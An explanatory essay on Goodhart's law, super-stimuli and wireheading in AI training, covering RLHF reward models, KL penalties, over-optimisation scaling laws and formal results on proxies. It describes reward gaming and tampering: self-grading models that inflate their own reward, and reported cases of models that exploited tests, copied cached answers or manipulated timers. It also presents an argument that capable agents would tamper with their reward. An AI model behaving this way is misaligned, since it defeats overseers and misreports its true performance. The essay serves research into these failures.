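# Goodhart's law, super-stimuli and wireheading: what optimisers settle on when their constraints are removed

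## The parts of the problem: goal, proxy, overseer and constraint

Goodhart's law, super-stimuli and wireheading are three ways that maximising a score can defeat the purpose behind it. Goodhart's law comes from economics. The term "super-stimulus" comes from the study of animal behaviour, where the usual example is a gull that prefers an oversized dummy egg to its own. Wireheading goes back to experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a button for stimulation and neglected to eat. AI researchers have adopted all three terms because the way they build systems is prone to the same problem. They choose a number to stand for what they want and use a search procedure to increase it.

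An *optimiser* is any process that searches among options for those that score highest on some measure, such as natural selection, a training algorithm or a planning program. The *intended objective* is what the designers or overseers wanted the optimiser to achieve. They can seldom measure that directly, so they use a *proxy*, a stand-in that is easier to measure. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law*, a reference page on a forum about rationality and AI, tells the story of a Soviet factory that planners graded on the number of shoes it made. That number is a good proxy for productivity while a factory makes ordinary shoes, but this factory increased it by switching to tiny shoes that nobody could wear.

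### A report-writer and its reviewer

Suppose that a company trains an AI system to write reports, and wants the reports to be true. It has no instrument that detects truth. It therefore hires a reviewer, who reads each report and enters a rating between 0 and 1 in a file. A training program reads the file and adjusts the system so that it writes more of whatever earned high ratings. That makes a chain of five parts:

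true reports → features of the text → the reviewer's impression → the recorded rating → the change in the system

Each part stands in for the one before it. True reports tend to have certain features, such as sources that exist and figures that add up. The reviewer forms an impression from those features, and the rating records that impression. The training program acts on the file and has no other contact with the reviewer or the truth. The reviewer is the *overseer*, the general term for whatever judges the output, whether a person, a test or another network. The rating is the *oversight signal*.

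### How a rating changes a system

The report-writer learns by *reinforcement learning*, which Sutton and Barto's standard textbook defines as learning which action to take in which situation so as to maximise a numerical reward. The learner tries actions, and those that bring high reward become more likely. It isn't given labelled examples of the correct action. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. For the report-writer, the situation is a request and the action is a text, so the policy assigns a probability to each report it might write. The designers' purpose influences the policy only through the reward.

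A human reviewer is too slow to rate everything a system produces in training. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) proposed the solution that developers still use. People compared pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and picked the better one. A second network learned to predict their choices, and the system trained on those predictions. Such a network, which estimates how people would rate an output, is called a *reward model*.

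*Learning from human feedback* (usually called RLHF, for "reinforcement learning from human feedback") applies this to language models. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions by giving it good examples. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. ChatGPT made the method famous. It is now one of several training stages, and another stage uses no reward model where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code. Some developers also replace the human raters with an AI judge.

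A reward model adds a link to the report-writer's chain, since the system now trains on a prediction of the reviewer's impression. Lambert calls the reward in RLHF "at best a proxy objective", and for that reason developers do not let the policy chase it freely. In the standard formula, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give it, the policy maximises

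average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

The reference model is a fixed model, typically the policy as it stood before this stage. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that distance is penalised. The penalty is a *constraint*, meaning anything that limits which options the optimiser can reach or how far it can push the proxy. Constraints need not be deliberate. A report-writer that cannot open the ratings file is constrained, and so is one that lacks the skill to make up a convincing source.

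### A different failure at each link

The first link is between truth and the features of the text. Thorough reports tend to be long, so it is reasonable for a rating to rise with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often do favour detailed answers, and sometimes ask for them. But a system can also gain length by repeating itself. Singhal (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined RLHF in three settings and found that longer outputs accounted for most of the rise in reward. A reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. Wang and colleagues describe the extra length as repeated statements, elaborate formatting and empty phrases. This is a plain example of Goodhart's law, in which a proxy that was good while nobody optimised for it gets worse once somebody does. The law covers four separate mechanisms by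 which that can happen.

The next link is between the text and the reviewer's impression of it. A competent reviewer responds to signs of good work, such as precise figures, a clear line of argument, and confidence where the evidence allows it. Those responses make up a *detector*, the part of an overseer (or of an animal, or a network) that reacts to signs of the thing wanted. Real findings come with gaps and doubts, which limit how strongly a true report can excite the detector. A report written to impress can include a figure for everything and no doubts, so it can rate higher than any true report on the same subject. It is then a *super-stimulus*, an input that excites a detector more than any natural example does, without supplying what the detector exists to find.

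The clearest cases so far involve AI judges. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites work in which AI judges rewarded responses that consisted only of punctuation or of stock phrases for opening a piece of reasoning, and adds that such errors can carry over to judges from other model families. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly, and a policy that produced apologies until training collapsed. A string of punctuation has no merit that could explain its score, so it is better evidence of a faulty judge than a persuasive but mistaken essay would be. It is weak evidence about human reviewers, who would not fall for punctuation. It is also hard to draw a line between these cases and padding. Length is a real sign of care that the system exaggerates, and reviewers may come to respond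 more strongly to the exaggerated sign than to the genuine one.

Between the impression and the recorded rating lies the ratings file. A report-writer that can edit the file can enter a 1 beside every report, whatever the reviewer thought. This is *wireheading*: raising the reward by controlling the process that measures or delivers it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists four parts of that process with which a system might interfere, and each has a counterpart in the reviewer's office:

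- the feedback that trains the reward model (the system puts pressure on the reviewer)
- the observation that the reward model judges (the reviewer sees one document and the client receives another)
- the code of the reward model (the system rewrites the rule that turns impressions into ratings)
- the place in memory that holds the reward (the system overwrites the number)

Padding changes none of these parts. It is *reward gaming*, which means earning high reward in an unintended way while leaving the measuring process intact. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction between gaming and tampering. The two need different remedies, because a better reward model would in principle cure gaming but would not stop a system from bypassing the reward model.

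In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested a setup close to the report-writer. They trained two small language models, of seven and eight billion parameters, on three tasks, one of which was to summarise a news story in a sentence. In one condition, the reward was an external score for the summary. In a second, the model also graded its own summary, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In a third, the model's own grade was the reward. With external scoring, one of the models reached about 0.20 on both reward and quality. When its own grade was the reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while quality was about 0.05. Overconfidence explains some of that gap, since self-grades exceeded quality by about 0.55 even when they didn't affect the reward, compared with 0.92 when they were the reward. The experimenters also gave the models the means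 of cheating, whereas a report-writer would have to find the file. More capable systems do find ways to cheat: *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites reports from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of leading models that exploited visible tests, copied cached answers or manipulated the timer that measured their performance.

*EvalSafetyGap* also warns against combining these behaviours into a single rate of "reward hacking", the usual name for all of them, because their mechanisms differ. Wang and colleagues sort them by where the exploit occurs. In one of their cases, which applies to the report-writer and any other system whose overseer checks only conclusions, a made-up argument that reaches the right answer earns the same score as a sound one.

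The last link, from the recorded rating to the change in the system, can work perfectly in all of these cases. The training program strengthens whatever came before a high rating, and the rating contains no information about how the system got it.

### The argument in five premises

Behind the three failures stands a general argument about where optimisers end up. It has five premises:

1. The oversight signal agrees with the intended objective only in some situations.
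2. Constraints keep the optimiser in those situations.
3. A capable enough optimiser loses the constraints or outmatches its overseer.
4. It then settles where the signal is highest.
5. There is a fact about what the designers intended, and by that standard the result is bad.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example of the goal, proxy and constraint. A system can answer a request with one of three reports. Each report has a true acceptability and an appeal unrelated to its merit. The reward gives acceptability a weight of 0.6 and appeal a weight of 0.4.

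| Report | Probability before training | True acceptability | Spurious appeal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the system almost always writes the first or second report, and the better of the two gets the higher reward. Across all its output, reward and acceptability have a correlation of about 0.88, so a company that tested its rating scheme on this output would conclude that the scheme worked. But the third report, which is the worst and which the system hardly ever writes, gets the highest reward.

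The effect of training on these reports depends on the penalty described above. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty gives each report its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If β is 0.1, for example, the third report's share grows only from 2 to about 4 per cent, and average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.82. If β is lowered to 0.005, which weakens the penalty but leaves the reward unchanged, the third report's share reaches 69 per cent. Average reward rises again, from 0.59 to 0.63, but average acceptability falls to 0.55, below where it started. Researchers use the term *over-optimisation* for this stage, in which the proxy score still rises while the intended objective gets worse.

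Premise 3 is a forecast that could come true in two ways. The report-writer might gain something it lacked, such as access to the file, or it might become so much better at writing than the reviewer is at reviewing that the reviewer's checks no longer catch anything. In a 2021 revision of their paper, Everitt and colleagues judged that the agents of the time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously, and expected tampering to become more common as agents became more capable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes a similar view of the largest constraint, which is that AI systems cannot currently overpower the people who run them, and calls it dangerous to count on this lasting.

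Africa and Ting give a short proof of premise 4. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that tampering always yields a reward of 1, that honest work yields at most r on average, where r is less than 1, and that the agent never loses the chance to tamper. Tampering then beats any honest action by at least 1 − r, however much or little the agent cares about the future. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues informally for the same conclusion, presenting tampering as the rational course for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. Both arguments concern agents that choose their actions for the sake of reward, and a system trained on rewards may or may not be such an agent.

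The first four premises concern where the optimiser ends up. Premise 5 concerns the standard by which that result counts as a failure, which someone who accepts the other four could still question. Formal work represents this standard with a symbol. Wang and colleagues write r* for the true, unobserved objective and define the "proxy gap" as r* minus the proxy reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward function from the implemented one. Both r* and the intended reward function have a definite value for every possible output. The company that asked for true reports, however, may never have considered a report in which every sentence is true but the one fact the client needed is missing. According to premise 5, what the company intended still determines whether that report is a failure.

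## Goodhart's law: why a proxy fails when it is optimised

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. The better-known version, from 1997, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, illustrates the law with a rule that banks must hold capital reserves of 3 per cent, exactly defined. Accountants adjust the balance sheets to meet the definition, and the figure becomes a worse guide to a bank's stability.

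Premise 1, that the oversight signal agrees with the intended objective only in some situations, rests largely on Goodhart's law. But the law does not explain why a proxy fails when it is optimised. This matters because a remedy for one cause of failure can be useless against another.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which a proxy fails. They imagine a regulator who cannot observe the goal directly and so accepts only cases where the proxy exceeds a threshold.

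The *regressional* mechanism is the mildest. A score is partly merit and partly luck, so anyone who selects the highest scores also selects for luck. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of picking a basketball team by height. The tall players will be better than average, but less exceptional in skill than in height. Selection does not change the link between height and skill, so one can test for this mechanism by checking whether measurements of both in ordinary players would have predicted the shortfall.

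*Extremal* failure occurs when selection reaches cases unlike any in which people had compared the proxy with the goal. A wind gauge may be accurate up to the speed its makers designed it for but read too low above that, so predictions based on measurements in weaker winds will underestimate the damage from stronger storms. The failure also appears in extreme cases that arise without any interference. The table of three reports in the last section contained an extremal case, because the system almost never wrote the report with the highest reward before training.

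*Causal* failure happens only when someone intervenes to change the proxy. People carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying an umbrella does not bring rain. This mechanism can be detected by comparing cases in which the proxy was already high with cases in which someone raised it. If the goal is present in the first group but missing from the second, the proxy was correlated with the goal but did not cause it. Padded reports fail in this way because a system that adds length directly leaves out the knowledge that made thorough reports long. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that raised an AI judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

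*Adversarial* failure involves another agent, with aims of its own, who knows about the measure. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A measure that works in secret and fails after its announcement has probably met this mechanism. The adversary doesn't have to falsify anything. Suppose that an employer hires on exam results, which reflect ability and exam technique. An employment agency that knows this can send candidates in whom good technique happens to go with loyalty to the agency. The employer then picks the top scores and gets the agency's friends. (Manheim and Garrabrant give the algebra for a case of this kind.)

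Demski and Garrabrant argue that a company training an AI system from scratch can still face an adversary, because a search through a large enough space of candidates will come across some that behave strategically. They also suggest that as optimisation gets stronger, the mechanisms tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. They offer this as a rough guide and don't prove it, but it is a reason not to treat success under mild optimisation as evidence about strong optimisation.

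### Ordinary noise

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let V be the true quality of a report and U = V + E the reviewer's rating, where E is the reviewer's error. Suppose V and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The company generates a number of reports and keeps the highest-rated one.

| Reports generated | Average rating of the winner (U) | Its average true quality (V) | Its average error (E) | Average V if the company could select on V itself |
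|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Quality and error have the same distribution and count equally towards the rating, so on average each supplies half of a high rating. A company that took the ratings at face value would expect twice the quality it gets. Quality still rises with every increase in selection, so optimising this proxy further never does harm, but the company always gets only about 71 per cent of the quality that error-free ratings would give it.

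The company can avoid the disappointment by halving every rating, as Bayes' theorem implies here. That corrects its expectations without changing which report it picks. In other cases the correction also changes the choice. Demski and Garrabrant consider an error that is always either +10 or −10, with even odds, while true quality has a standard deviation of 1. A rating of 11 then almost certainly means a quality of 1, and a rating of −7 means a quality of 3, so a judge who knew how the errors were distributed would pick the report with the lower rating. Designers often don't know this distribution, and they can't make the correction without it.

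### When errors have heavier tails

Using a bell curve in the calculation may make optimisation look safer than it is. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Kwa and Thomas, 2023) showed that the result changes completely depending on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

Normal distributions are light-tailed. Of the cases at least 4 standard deviations above the average, fewer than 1 per cent reach 5. Extreme values of V or E are therefore very unlikely, and a very high rating most likely comes from a fairly good report with a fairly large error. If the error is heavy-tailed, the larger it already is, the more likely it is to be at least one unit larger still. An enormous rating then most likely comes from an ordinary report with an extreme error. As the company raises its threshold,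 the average quality of the accepted reports rises at first, then falls back to what it would have been with no selection.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the exact conditions:

- V and E are independent.
- V has a finite average.
- E is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is very large, the reason is almost always that one of them is.
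- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of E by more than a linear factor. In symbols, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(E > t) tends to 0 for some p greater than 1.

In that case, the average of V among reports rated at least t tends to the overall average of V as t grows. If instead the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, as it is for a normal or bounded error, and V has no upper limit, the average of V among those reports grows without limit.

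"Catastrophic" is a strong word for the result under these conditions. The company loses everything it gained by selecting, but it ends up no worse off than if it had picked a report at random. Raising the threshold can push average quality below that level only if the error depends on quality.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two real reward models. They used one to score 16,000 texts from a language model, and each to score 30,000 random strings. The scores of the language model's texts looked roughly normal. The result for one of the two sets of random strings was ambiguous, and a search for strings with unusually high scores found nothing dramatic. This is moderately good evidence that catastrophic Goodhart isn't the usual problem today, although a light-tailed score only suggests a light-tailed error, and no search could cover all possible strings.

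Reward models still go wrong under optimisation, as measured curves of over-optimisation show. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the assumption of independence is at fault. In their example, a reviewer judges very good and very bad reports perfectly, but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on reports whose quality lies between −1 and 1. The reviewer is unbiased at every level of quality and the errors are light-tailed. Yet the highest ratings go almost entirely to mediocre reports that were overrated by chance, and the average quality of the selected reports never rises above about 1, however strict the selection. Some dependence is likely in practice, since ambitious work is often harder to judge than routine work.

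These results also treat optimisation as a filter that keeps whatever scores above a threshold. Training adjusts a system in many small steps and can lead to different outputs from the ones a filter would keep.

### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined *Goodhart's curse* for what happens when a statistical error called the *optimiser's curse* combines with a mistaken definition of the goal. The Arbital article on it starts with auctions. Even if every bidder's estimate of an item's worth is unbiased, the winner is likely to have overestimated it, which is known as the winner's curse. The optimiser's curse is the same effect in decisions, where the action with the highest estimated value tends to be one whose estimate is too high. The effect is worse when some estimates are noisier than others. In the article's example, five actions are worth $10 each and their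 estimates have a standard deviation of $2, while five others lose $20 each and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Somebody who takes the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about nine times in ten.

Better estimates would cure the optimiser's curse, but Goodhart's law can still apply because the AI may be estimating the wrong thing. Yudkowsky distinguishes three things: the true values V; a formal target T, which the designers give the AI in the hope that it captures V; and the AI's current estimate U of T. As the AI learns, U gets closer to T, but any gap between T and V remains.

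Suppose the designers define human values by some property of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats what people say as evidence about its target, T, so it heeds a warning not to kill the cat. Later it can scan a brain in full, and it calculates that giving people heroin best satisfies the definition. People shout at it to stop, but it learns nothing new about T from their shouting. The AI is searching for high values of the proxy U, not trying to cheat anyone. Those high values are unusually common where U exceeds the true value V, and a more powerful AI searches more widely and finds more of these cases.

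The article says that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse, and it credits Garrabrant with pointing out that a normal distribution escapes the worst of it. It hints at what the conditions might be with an example. An AI that maximised human happiness would produce more smiles than there are now, while one that maximised smiles would produce microscopic smiley faces and no happiness. The good outcome therefore scores above average on the proxy but nowhere near its maximum. Kwa and Thomas present their theorem as progress on the missing conditions, and it is progress for independent errors. Their model of random error does not cover the heroin example, which involves a systematic mistake in the definition.

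### Proxies that cannot mislead

A designer might still hope for a proxy that is incomplete but safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined this kind of safety in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, one scores higher on the proxy and the other has the higher true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

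In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which would be worth twice as much to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot always follows a fixed plan.

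That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans just the attic earns 1 on the proxy and 1 in true reward. One that cleans both the attic and the kitchen nine days in ten, and does nothing on the tenth, averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 in true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is general. Their result covers any set of policies that includes every small change in the action probabilities around some starting policy. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be useless, because one of the two measures gives every policy the same value. The proof is short for policies that can remember earlier events. A robot can toss a weighted coin at the start to decide whether to follow a best policy or a worst one, and any other policy is worth the same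 as some such coin toss. If the proxy and the true reward matched a policy with different weights, a coin with a weight halfway between them would score higher than that policy on one measure and lower on the other. In an unhackable pair the weights must therefore agree for every policy, so the rankings agree too.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are close to optimal, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain all the small changes it requires. But for any finite list of policies, such as the fixed cleaning plans, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently.

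But the definition is very strict. It counts any reversal, however small. It also counts a policy with high true reward that scores badly on the proxy, even though optimisation is unlikely to find such a policy. In the cleaning example, a robot that maximises the hackable proxy cleans the attic and the bedroom every day, and the owner gets at least two thirds of the possible reward. Skalse and colleagues themselves call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking".

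### From an unavoidable gap to an unavoidable collapse

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that general-purpose AI can't avoid a gap between what developers intend and what the system does, and that under strong optimisation this gap plausibly leads to collapse. They attribute the gap partly to training, which never quite produces a system that maximises its objective. The network may be unable to represent the ideal solution, the training data are finite, and the training program stops before it finds the best solution available. For example, a vision model trained to recognise insects in photographs may come to rely on the leaves in the background. These errors can't offset one another, so any one of them is enough to leave a gap. They also attribute the gap to the objective itself, which is only a stand-in for human preferences that are vague, depend on context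 and leave many cases undecided.

This is a strong argument for premise 1. The argument that a gap between proxy and goal leads to collapse is much weaker. Maier and colleagues base it on recent theorems about the discrepancy between the two. When the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, optimising the proxy stays useful. As the discrepancy's tail gets heavier, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. They call the harmful case a "plausible default", because the discrepancy can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained.

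Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover particular families of distributions. They also say that nobody can measure the tail of the discrepancy, because nobody can write down the true goal, and they conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the tail is heavy. Having many ways to go wrong also doesn't determine how often the largest errors occur.

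They also describe the intermediate case misleadingly, saying that optimisation becomes useless when the correlation between proxy and goal tends to zero among the top-scoring candidates. In the example with normal noise, the correlation between rating and quality is 0.71 over all reports and about 0.25 among the top thousandth, and it tends to zero as selection gets stricter, yet average quality keeps rising. The correlation shrinks because the top ratings are so close together that luck explains most of the differences between them.

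Some gaps between rating and quality do no damage. As Wahi points out, a rating that is always too high by the same amount still puts every output in the right order. Light-tailed error that is independent of quality is nearly as harmless once enough outputs are generated, but it can do damage before then. Suppose that ratings are perfect except that one report in a thousand contains a phrase that adds 10 points, whatever the report's quality. This error is light-tailed because it never exceeds 10 points. The top-rated of 100 reports has an average quality of 2.27. The top-rated of 1,000 has an average quality of only 1.37, because more often than not at least one of them contains the phrase, and such a report gets the top rating. With far more reports, many contain the phrase and quality decides which of those is rated highest, but the company would have to generate over 50,000 to get back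 to 2.27.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies the same procedure, known as best-of-n, in which a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks one. Its main theorem states that as n grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The average can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Only the rise followed by a fall fits the usual picture of Goodhart's law, so the theorem is weaker than its title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", suggests.

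Even this theorem is too general, because it covers any bounded true reward. In the phrase example, quality rises, falls and rises again, and it would still do so if it were bounded. For best-of-n, the theorem holds when true quality changes direction at most once as the rating increases.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues had a small language model write 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They built a proxy that matched the true reward except among its highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. As they chose the top-scoring response from more and more candidates, the true reward rose and then fell. Even when the proxy was exactly right about 95 per cent of responses and wrong only about the top 5 per cent, a less greedy way of choosing earned about 10 per cent more true reward than always taking the highest score, once there were roughly 50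 candidates.

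## What constraints do, and what happens when they are removed

Choosing from fewer candidates, or choosing less greedily, limits how far an optimiser can push its proxy. According to Premise 2, limits like these keep an optimiser in the situations where its proxy and its goal agree. But constraints limit different things, and not all of them have this effect.

| What the constraint limits | Example for the report-writer | How the constraint can disappear |
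|---|---|---|
| Options within reach | It cannot open the ratings file | It gains access, or new technology opens another route |
| Resources | It has 100 hours of computing time for each report | The company buys more computers |
| Distance from known behaviour | A penalty grows as its reports become less like the reference model's | Developers weaken the penalty to get more improvement |
| Time spent optimising | Training ends after a fixed number of steps | Developers train for longer |

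### A goal with two parts

Suppose the report-writer divides its computing time between polishing a report (a hours) and checking its facts (b hours). True quality is V = √a + √b, so each extra hour on either task adds less than the one before. The reviewer notices only polish, so the proxy is U = √a. The report-writer has at most 100 hours in total (a + b ≤ 100) and starts with 48 of them unused.

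| | a | b | Proxy U | True quality V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 16 | 36 | 4 | 10 |
| Maximises U but must leave b alone | 64 | 36 | 8 | 14 |
| Maximises U and may take hours from b | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Maximises V itself | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |

While the system cannot change the hours spent on checking, it reaches 99 per cent of the best possible quality, even though its proxy ignores half of the goal. When it is allowed to take hours from checking, it takes all of them. The proxy rises from 8 to 10, and the whole gain in true quality disappears. Without this constraint, the system ends at V = 10 wherever it starts, so a company that began with 16 hours of polishing and 64 of checking (V = 12) would end up worse off.

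Relaxing the other constraint, the limit on hours, has the opposite effect. With 400 hours instead of 100, even a system that does no checking reaches V = 20. Polishing competes with checking because hours are limited. A constraint can therefore protect the parts of a goal that the proxy leaves out or force the optimiser to sacrifice them. Premise 2 holds for the rule that protects checking but not for the limit on hours.

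### What an omission can cost

The damage in this example has a limit, because nobody can spend less than zero hours on checking. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when the damage has no limit. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot optimises a proxy that mentions only some of them. They make these assumptions:

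- The person's utility is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- Every attribute uses up a limited resource, so the robot cannot raise all of them for ever.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy is continuous, leaves out at least one attribute, and rises whenever an attribute that it mentions rises.
- The robot eventually brings the proxy to its highest feasible value, or raises it without limit if there is no highest value.

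If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could take a little more from that attribute and raise the proxy further. This need not be a disaster. If quality were a + b, moving an hour from checking to polishing would leave it unchanged.

The main theorem gives the condition under which the result is a disaster. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the set of states that the resources allow and that give at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Then for any u, however low, the robot ends with utility no higher than u, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Without compactness, this guarantee fails. Diminishing returns produce compactness under mild technical conditions.

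The proof starts from a state with the highest proxy value among those with utility of at least u. Compactness ensures that such a state exists. Slightly reducing an omitted attribute in that state frees resources, and spending them on an attribute the proxy includes raises the proxy above its value in any state with utility of at least u. A robot that maximises the proxy must therefore end up with utility below u.

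The theorem covers every optimisation method, but it applies only to the end of the process, so it can't be used to predict how soon the harm begins. It also assumes a proxy that never stops rising. If the reviewer's rating reached its maximum at 64 hours of polish, the report-writer would have no reason to take any hours from checking.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work in this model if utility is concave and resource costs are convex. In one, the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant, so the designer can choose a proxy whose gains are also gains in true utility. This is the rule that protected checking. But the robot would have to protect a long list of things that its designers never mentioned.

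Another remedy is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe move is to switch it off at once. But if the robot wastes nothing, the person can build the proxy from the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resource, and small steps will raise true utility. For example, at 64 hours of polishing and 36 of checking, an extra hour is worth more in checking, so the person would switch the proxy to √b. The robot must move slowly enough for the person to keep up and must not interfere with the revisions.

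Combining the two remedies leads to the best state. At each step, the person gives the robot only the most and least valuable attributes to trade against each other, and the robot holds everything else constant.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Nobody can list all the attributes of a good answer from a language model, let alone hold the unmentioned ones constant. Developers therefore limit the policy's overall distance from the reference model, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the formula for RLHF. For a new policy P and a reference policy Q, that distance is

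KL = the sum over all outputs x of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence is zero if the policies are identical, and it is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. For the three reports in the first section's table, the policy trained with β = 0.1 was 0.2 nats from its starting point. The policy trained with β = 0.005, which mostly wrote the worst report, was 2.3 nats away. Best-of-n selection moves the policy by at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for 10 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000.

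In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes with this distance. Human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and recorded the gold score.

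With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − γd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − γ log d)

The constants α and γ depend on the method and the reward model. The score starts at zero, rises, and then falls. It peaks at d = α/(2γ) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/γ − 1) for reinforcement learning. Optimising to twice the peak distance with best-of-n, or about 2.7 times with reinforcement learning, erases the whole improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

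Larger reward models and more data gave higher peak gold scores, but the size of the language model being optimised mattered much less. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is some evidence that more capable systems don't automatically over-optimise more, but it comes from only two model sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate its overseer deliberately.

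Ordinary noise alone would not make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure outside the reward model's training data. They interpret α as reflecting the milder, regressional loss and γ the extremal loss.

One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and got the highest gold score of the three, 0.55 against 0.48 for the sponge, although the sponge is the right answer. The gold model is an imperfect judge, so the curves measure only the gap between two reward models, not the gap between a reward model and what people want.

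Some newer methods train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements of the answers replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

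### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy may move K nats from its starting point and learns from M comparisons. A fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that the average gain in gold reward cannot exceed

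σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy has no information about any others. It can do no better than pick the best relevant answer from those, and the best of N normal draws lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and proxies that achieve this limit to within a constant factor.

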